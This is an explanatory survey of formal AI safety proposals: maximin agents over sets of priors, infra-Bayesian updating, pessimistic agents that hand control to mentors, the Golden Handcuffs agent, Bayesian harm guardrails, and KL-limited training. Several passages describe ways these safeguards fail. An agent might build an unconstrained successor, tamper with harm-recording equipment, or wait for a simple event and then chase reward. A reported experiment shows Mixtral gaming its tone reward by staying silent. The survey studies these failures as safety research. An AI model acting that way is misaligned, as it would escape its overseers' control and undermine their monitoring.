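Suppose the agent's set contains every prior of the form (1 − ε)ξ + ερ, where ξ is the base mixture, ρ is any environment and ε is a fixed number below 1. One possible ρ gives a reward of 0 at every step, whatever the agent does. No value can be lower than 0, so this ρ gives every policy its lowest possible value. A policy's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the components, so the lowest value of a policy π over the set is (1 − ε)V(π, ξ). The maximin rule therefore ranks policies exactly as the base prior does.

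With ε = 0.1, the known option has a worst-case value of 0.72 and the untried one 0.75, so the agent tries the untried option, as it also does with ε = 0.9. If ξ is a universal mixture, the maximin agent explores, protects its goals and treats its off switch just as AIXI would under ξ. A single prior with a 4% contaminant that puts a trap behind the untried option would have kept the agent from trying it. Adding all the other contaminants removes this caution, because one of them is equally bad for the known option.

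Minimax regret also selects trying if the agent compares only these two policies. With ε = 0.1, staying could do worse than trying by as much as 0.13, while trying could do worse than staying by at most 0.07. Walley's and Levi's rules allow either policy unless ε is below about 0.032.

A maximin agent is cautious only if the contaminants lower the worst-case value of some actions more than others. Suppose every contaminant must match ξ as long as the agent keeps to the known option, but may do anything once it tries the other. The worst of these contaminants is the trap, so the agent stays with the known option once ε exceeds 0.04, as it did with a single prior. Contaminants that make only the known option fail can instead lead the agent to explore. If the base prior gives the trap a probability of 0.10, the untried option is worth 0.765 and the agent would normally stay, but with these contaminants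 it switches to the untried option once ε exceeds about 0.044.

A designer might instead let the set contain every environment that agrees with ξ about what happens under the agent's present policy. The set then includes an environment that permanently punishes any departure from that policy, so the maximin agent keeps to it as long as it has any positive value, just as it would under a dogmatic prior. This happens even though the set seems neutral, since experience under the present policy cannot distinguish between the environments in it.

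A different kind of neighbourhood also produces caution. According to Watson and Holmes, the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent apply the worst-case rule to all distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of a base distribution. The worst of these gives more weight than the base distribution does to possibilities in which the chosen action does badly, so it differs between actions. In the two-option problem with a base trap probability of 0.02, a divergence of about 0.025 (in natural-log units) is enough to make the agent stay.

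### Updating each prior separately

The result for unrestricted contaminants survives Bayesian updating. After history h, let m be the probability that ξ gave to the percepts so far. The most damaging contaminant is an environment that predicted those percepts with certainty and gives a reward of 0 from now on. Its posterior weight is

λ = ε / ((1 − ε)m + ε),

which is the largest weight any contaminant can have. The lowest value of a policy is then (1 − λ)V(π, ξ, h). Since λ doesn't depend on what the agent does next, the ranking is still that of ξ.

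The guaranteed values shrink. With ε = 0.1 and m equal to one in a million, the known option's worst-case value falls from 0.72 to about 0.000007. An exact maximiser would still rank the options correctly, but one that rounded values to the nearest thousandth couldn't tell them apart.

With other sets of priors, updating can perversely change the agent's choice. Suppose every prior gives the trap a probability of exactly 0.02, and a warning lamp is meant to be on if there is a trap and off if there isn't. The lamp is right with some probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent knows nothing more about its reliability. Before looking at the lamp, the agent values the untried option at 0.833 and plans to try it.

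If the lamp is on, the probability of a trap ranges from 0.2% to 15.5%, depending on how reliable the lamp is. If the lamp is off, the range is the same, because a dark lamp is evidence of a trap when the lamp is usually wrong. Either way, the worst-case value of the untried option drops to 0.72, and the maximin agent stays with the known one. This is dilation, in which every possible observation widens the range of probabilities.

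Before it looks at the lamp, the agent judges that the best plan is to try the option whatever the lamp shows, but it can foresee that it won't follow this plan if it looks. It would therefore give up as much as 0.033 per step to keep the lamp covered. An agent that minimises its largest regret without randomising changes its mind in the same way. Walley's and Levi's rules permit this change but don't require it, so an agent that uses them could stick to its plan.

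Arguments that an agent will listen to people often depend on the assumption that free information can't make the agent's prospects worse. But a maximin agent that is unsure how reliable a person's answers are could be better off by its own standard if it doesn't hear them.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor. Its update rule prevents this clash between plans and later choices. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains the rule with a game in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent considers two environments possible and assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says, but if the coin lands heads, it gets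 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent only has to choose what to say when the coin lands heads. Evaluated before the toss, the plan that says "heads" in that case has a value of 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while the plan that says "tails" has values of 0.5 and 0.75. The maximin plan is therefore to say "tails" whichever way the coin lands.

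Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, saying "heads" is worth 1 or 0 and saying "tails" is worth 0 or 1, depending on the environment. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". The infra-Bayesian agent instead records what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails.

| Environment | Contribution from the tails branch | Total if it says "heads" now | Total if it says "tails" now |
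|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the general form. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor (not the posterior weight above) and b is a constant. It assigns a return function f, which gives each history its total reward, the value

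λE_μ[f] + b,

and the agent uses the lowest such value in the set. When an observation rules out some histories, the update removes them from μ and adds their contribution to b. It then rescales all the pairs together. If the set has only one member, b adds the same amount to every choice and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

In the warning lamp example, this bookkeeping gives a worst-case value, before any rescaling, of 0.833 for trying the option and 0.79 for staying. The agent therefore tries the option as planned and no longer has a reason to cover the lamp. But its choice now depends on what it would have done and earned in situations that did not arise.

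The framework also lets an agent put ordinary probabilities on hypotheses that are sets. For example, the unrestricted contamination class puts weight 1 − ε on the precise hypothesis ξ and weight ε on a hypothesis that excludes nothing. The second hypothesis has the same worst case for every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

### Worlds outside the hypothesis class

AIXI considers every computable world, but a computable agent inside the world has to use simpler hypotheses, and the world may match none of them exactly. Diffractor and Vanessa propose that such an agent learn true but partial facts instead. For example, a hypothesis might be that every other bit is 0, with any distribution allowed over the rest.

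*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening post of Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, illustrates the difficulty with a forecaster who assumes a sequence comes from independent tosses of a biased coin. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the forecaster gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that won't appear in the next run. More data never corrects the error, because each run is twice as long as the one before.

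The post's second example involves two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A player who bets gains $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes his answers have no influence on whether he is right, so he expects to gain 5 cents and bets. But Omega can foresee his answers and ask a question he will get wrong, unless he would get both right. He has only a one-in-four chance of that, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

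Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian player, considers every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever she answers, she would lose money under one of them, so she refuses to bet. If Omega were choosing at random, her refusal would cost her the 5 cents. Bob could also avoid losing money by giving enough weight to the hypothesis that Omega exploits his answers, but he would have to think of that hypothesis first.

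Infra-Bayesians use the "Nirvana trick" to represent environments that respond to an agent's policy, such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor, Omega, expected the player to take only that box. A maximin agent that treats the opaque box as either full or empty takes both boxes, since that guarantees $1,000. The trick adds a rule that any action contradicting the prediction leads to "Nirvana", an imaginary state of enormous reward, so the worst case never includes a wrong prediction. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

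Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In an environment whose probabilities were partly unspecified, it had lower worst-case regret than standard agents, as one would hope from an agent designed around the worst case. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. The implementation covers only problems without states, in which no action has lasting consequences, so it has not been tested on traps.

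### Learning with guarantees against the worst case

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies how fast such an agent can learn in a bandit problem. The agent repeatedly chooses between actions, called arms, with unknown payoffs. Each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions, from which an adversary picks one every round. She proves upper limits on regret for some natural classes of hypotheses, where regret is the shortfall from what the agent could guarantee itself if it knew the sets.

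Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a much wider range of problems. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict its own movements with ordinary probabilities but can only narrow people's behaviour down to a set of distributions. A model M assigns such a set to each action, and the environment may choose from it differently every round, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. Over T rounds, regret against M is

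T × (the best worst-case reward under M) − (the agent's expected total reward).

The agent needs a class containing at least one model that the environment never violates, but that model doesn't have to describe the environment completely. If several models are true, an agent with low regret against all of them gets at least roughly the reward that the most favourable one guarantees. A model that excludes nothing is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The choice of models therefore matters here, much as the choice of contaminants did.

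The learning algorithm works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who profits if that model is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The prices keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit indefinitely and the forecasts have to improve. However, a forecast can agree with a true model and still be too high. For example, if the model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model but overestimates the reward. A separate, pessimistic bettor profits from such overestimates.

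For decision problems played in episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound on total regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew with its two-thirds power. With a hundred times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret falls by a factor of about 10, and the old one by about 4.6. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. The bound also doesn't cover an agent with only one life, because it assumes that each episode starts afresh, which limits the harm from a trap to the rest of one episode.

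### Missing probability as ignorance

The probabilities that one of AIXI's hypotheses gives to the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter suggest interpreting the missing probability as ignorance rather than as a chance of death. On that reading, AIXI's hypotheses already contain something like a set of priors. For example, if only two percepts are possible and a hypothesis gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.39, it represents every distribution that gives them at least those probabilities, with the remaining 0.01 divided between them in any way.

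To value a policy under such a hypothesis, they use the Choquet integral, a form of expectation for probabilities that don't add up. For a non-negative utility u and a hypothesis ν, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 upwards.

This equals the expected value for ordinary probabilities. For the hypotheses AIXI uses, it equals the lowest expected value over the distributions each hypothesis allows, so the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation.

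If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals AIXI's standard value function, so the standard agent already applies a maximin rule to its ignorance. Unlike the ignorance in unrestricted contamination, this ignorance can differ between actions, so the agent avoids actions whose consequences its hypotheses leave unspecified.

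The two interpretations give different results when 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example of a safe action with reward 1 and a dangerous one with reward 2, the risk of death reduced the dangerous action's value to 2/3. If the missing probability instead represents ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step. The dangerous action then has a value of 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

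Under the Choquet integral, lowering both rewards by 0.6 lowers both values by 0.6, so the shift no longer reverses the agent's preference. Negative rewards don't make missing probability attractive either. When rewards lie between −1 and 0, the agent expects the worst continuation, a reward of −1 forever, and so avoids missing probability.

Wyeth and Hutter also find that the Choquet value has a computational advantage. A program can approximate it from below whenever the utility function is continuous and can itself be approximated from below by a program. This is not guaranteed under the death interpretation. They caution that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute that probability instead.

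## Pessimistic agents that hand control to a mentor

A maximin agent that assumes the worst about unfamiliar actions may never find out that one of them is better than the ones it knows. If it explores without help, it will eventually try fatal actions too. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give the agent a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, and leave the risky exploring to the mentor.

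### Assuming the worst among plausible worlds

At each step, the agent keeps its most probable world models, adding them in order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds β. It then applies the maximin rule to these models. In the two-option problem, where the trap has probability 0.02, an agent with β = 0.95 keeps only the good environment and tries the untried option. With β = 0.99, it also keeps the trap, so the untried option has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent stays with the known one.

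To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over whenever the agent's worst-case value is 0. Suppose the agent with β = 0.99 is sure its mentor would try the untried option, and the margin is equally likely to be anything up to 2. The agent then asks for help about once every 41 steps, and a mentor who knows the option is safe can show the agent the better reward.

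Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The result requires a prior that gives positive weight to the true environment and to the mentor's policy, and true rewards that stay above some positive minimum.

Their safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. Consider an environment μ_E that matches the true environment μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterward. Like the threat in a dogmatic prior, μ_E keeps its weight relative to μ until E happens. As long as the agent keeps μ_E among its models, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself is ever the first to cause E is at most

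(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. The designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognise it. The agent's class of models does have to contain μ_E, so a program must be able to check for E within the time and memory limits that define the class.

The bound requires extreme pessimism if the prior is broad. If μ has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and adding the threat takes another 30 bits, 1 − β must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁴² to keep the risk under 1%. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could begin with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action. The posterior after that period would become the new prior and could give the true environment much more weight.

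A mentor who would never cause an event alone may still complete one that the agent has brought close to happening. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This happens with probability 1, however large β is. If β is close enough to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor makes it.

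### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain similar caution from a single prior in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. An agent that has learned to expect good rewards can gain little by trying something new, but it believes it could lose a lot. In the two-option problem, the agent would avoid the untried option once the trap's probability exceeded 0.05% if the trap gave −100 per step, compared with 5.9% if the trap gave 0.

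The agent normally follows the policy that is optimal in its mixture ξ. Ebtekar and Cohen call this the optimising policy. If the highest value the agent can predict is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action. A mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and keeps control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. These periods become rarer over time, but they also become longer because a mentor's strategy may take a long time to show results. If there are several mentors, the agent picks one according to fixed probabilities.

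With γ = 0.99, random handovers alone leave mentors in charge for much of the agent's early life.

| Step | Chance of starting a mentor period | Length of the period | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 10⁶ | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 10⁹ | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 10¹² | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

### Stopping complexity

The safety theorem for this agent depends on the length of the shortest program that can pick out the present moment. Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced the idea in *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016). Andreev, Posobin and Shen explain it in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (2017) using directions to an exit on a long road. "Take the Nth exit" needs more bits as N grows, while "take the first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge"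 isn't allowed, because the driver would have to know what lies ahead.

The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history in order and halts exactly at its end. A program that halts the first time an event E happens needs only a constant number of bits more than K(E), the length of the shortest program that recognises E. A history that ends at the first occurrence of a simply described event therefore has low stopping complexity. To halt at the thousandth occurrence, the program also has to specify the number 1,000.

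Most moments have high stopping complexity, since fewer than 2ⁿ moments in any history can have a complexity below n. For n = 20, the limit is about a million moments in the agent's entire life. Some moments with low stopping complexity will be unimportant. For example, a short program can count to 1,000,000, so the millionth step has low stopping complexity even if nothing happens then.

### Why a new event brings in a mentor

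A universal prior is equivalent to running the reference machine on random bits. Some of these random programs consist of a short wrapper, b bits long, followed by the interleaved bits of two other programs. The first produces percepts in the ordinary way, while the second reads the history as it unfolds and may halt. The wrapper passes the percepts on unchanged unless the second program halts, after which it sets every reward to −L.

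Let M be the probability that a random program halts exactly at the end of the present history. The percept-producing program is itself a random draw from the universal prior, so on average it predicted the history just as well as ξ did. The threat has therefore lost no weight, and the agent's probability of receiving −L forever from now on is at least 2⁻ᵇM. All other rewards are at most 1, so the agent's value is at most

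1 − (L + 1) · 2⁻ᵇM.

This is −1 or less once M reaches 2^(b+1)/(L + 1). If E has just happened for the first time, M is at least 2^−K(E), up to a constant factor. So if L is large enough, the agent hands control to a mentor immediately.

The same calculation applies to a history that ends with an action the agent is considering. An action that would cause E for the first time has a value of −1 or less, whereas the optimising policy acts only when its best action is worth more than −1. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that the optimising policy never causes E before a mentor does if

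L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C).

The constant C covers the wrapper and similar overheads and depends on the reference machine. The weight of the true environment doesn't appear in this condition because the wrapper attaches a threat to the whole mixture. Cohen and Hutter's threat has to copy the true environment, so it starts with even less weight than that environment.

The guarantee weakens after a mentor has caused E. L would have to be about 100,000 times larger to stop the optimising policy from causing any of the first thousand occurrences of E.

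### What the guarantees ask of the prior

Two other results hold for any countable class of environments, provided that the prior gives the true environment a weight w > 0 and that true rewards are never negative. One limits how often the agent hands over control because its predicted value is too low. The expected number of such steps is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w).

For the value to fall to −1, the agent must assign negative rewards a probability of at least 1/L, with nearer steps weighted more heavily. Each time such a reward doesn't arrive, the hypotheses that predicted it lose weight. As for any Bayesian forecaster, the total prediction error is limited by ln(1/w), but each handover may use up only a tiny fraction of that limit.

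As an illustration, take γ = 0.99 and an event with K(E) = 20.

| C | w | L needed | Limit on expected steps handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 7.4 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 2⁻¹¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹⁵ |

At one step per second, 7.4 × 10¹² steps would take more than 230,000 years. The limit rises by only 10% if the true environment takes ten more bits to describe, but adding ten bits to C multiplies both L and the limit by about 1,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that C exists but don't estimate it. Twenty bits is also very little for describing a catastrophe. If recognising one required a one-kilobyte program, L would have to be about 10²⁴¹¹.

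The other result bounds the agent's shortfall, which is the amount by which its best mentor's value exceeds its own at each step. Over T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls grows no faster than about T^(2/3) ln T, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The bound's largest term is proportional to both L² and ln(1/w). With a single mentor and the values in the first row of the table, the bound is uninformative until about 3 × 10⁶¹ steps have passed, because before then it exceeds the largest possible sum. The agent may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

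A prior that makes learning easier can make the safety condition harder to meet. Suppose a theorist moves 99.9% of the prior to the true environment, which is deterministic and previously had weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The factor ln(1/w) drops from 69 to 0.001. But the true environment contains no threats, and because it predicts better than the old mixture, the old mixture may eventually keep only about 2⁻¹¹⁰ of the posterior. The threats' posterior weight shrinks with it, so L might have to be 2¹¹⁰ times larger to compensate. The new prior is still universal, so the theorem still holds, but with a much larger C. A large enough L exists for each universal prior, but no single L works for all of them.

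A large L also makes the agent easier to steer. In the two-option problem, under a dogmatic prior, a punishment of 0 needed a 4% share to keep the agent on the known option, while a punishment of −10⁹ needs a share of only about 3 in 100 billion. Such a threat may not lead the agent to hand control to a mentor, because the agent still expects good rewards if it obeys. The threat can't make the optimising policy cause a new event that L is large enough to cover, but it can determine which familiar things the agent does.

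### Limits that Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge

The agent is incomputable. Cohen and Hutter's restriction to events that a program can check quickly would make it computable, but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that developers could adapt neural networks for this, since some researchers attribute the success of these networks to a similar preference for simple explanations.

The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike. It will refuse to be the first to achieve anything that is easy to describe but beyond the mentors. More adventurous mentors would help only if someone could establish that they were safe. Even a careful mentor may make mistakes after taking over in a situation that the optimising policy created. Ebtekar and Cohen say that more research is needed on how feasible it is for mentors to avoid bad events in such conditions.

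Finally, the agent might build a successor without its constraints. The mentor might then be unable to stop the successor, even after taking control of the original agent. The safety theorem rules this out only if L is large enough for the shortest program that detects when such a successor is built, and no mentor has already built one.

### Bounding the probability of harm

A separate system could instead check each action that an agent proposes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can miss a danger that only this member sees, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct member's.

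Their guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if any kept theory gives a probability of harm above a chosen limit. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk. In the two-option problem, it keeps the trap theory and blocks the untried option if α is at most 0.02, but if α is 0.05, it drops that theory and detects no danger.

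When observations are independent draws from a fixed source, the guardrail doesn't need α. It can use the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and after enough data this theory will never underestimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues don't say how much data is enough. An agent's actions also usually change what it observes, so its observations are rarely independent draws from a fixed source.

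Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent choosing between ten slot machines, where a reward above a certain threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode. The prior was uniform over 1,024 theories, so a 90% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.0001. The agent died often when α was close to 1. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. They list this excess of caution among their open problems, along with the difficulty of calculating the posterior.

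Harm can also go unrecorded. One theory may predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the equipment records it. Like the rival hypotheses about reward, the two theories keep their relative weights while the equipment works. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both and could block the first attempt to tamper with the equipment, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

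### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models commonly limit how far training can move a model from a base model that imitates people, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from the base model. This would be safe if the base model were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person, because the divergence would be infinite if the policy gave any probability to an action that the person would never take.

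A Bayesian imitator can't rule out every action that the person it imitates would never take. Suppose it gives one such action a 1% probability. A policy that matches the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that new situations make the problem much worse. For every model of the person, the imitator's class also contains a version that behaves identically until some event E and then pursues the agent's reward. No evidence can distinguish the two before E happens, so the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour a weight that depends only on how many bits it takes to describe E, the reward and a few other details. If that description takes 50 bits, a policy allowed 50 bits of divergence from the imitator over its lifetime can wait for E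 and then do almost anything to maximise its reward.

The Golden Handcuffs agent becomes cautious because a universal prior can't predict what will follow a simple new event, but here the same uncertainty allows the agent to act. More training data hardly helps, because the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

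Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a chat and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. With an allowance of 20 nats (units of divergence based on natural logarithms) for the whole conversation, the model learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. Starting the silence used most of the allowance, and continuing it used very little. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching 89% of the time. The experiment shows that a training process can exploit an imitator's tolerance for simple behaviour but, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, not that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the theory also requires.

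Their remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) as the base. This imitator selects plausible models of the person by the same α rule as the guardrail. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, and asks the person with the remaining probability. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the imitator never takes that action on its own. As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator's probability for each action is no higher than the person's. A policy's divergence from the person is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator.

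In a toy problem with about half a million models of a travel agent, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and none of the agency's demanding clients left. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

The guarantee again requires α to be less than δ times the prior weight of the truth, which here is the true model of the person. The designers have to estimate that weight, and Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below it. They add that the weight also depends on the programming language, and that there are no clear criteria for choosing one. If the true model were 20 bits longer than the designers assumed, an α set a thousand times below the estimated weight would be about a thousand times above the actual weight, and the guarantee would no longer apply.
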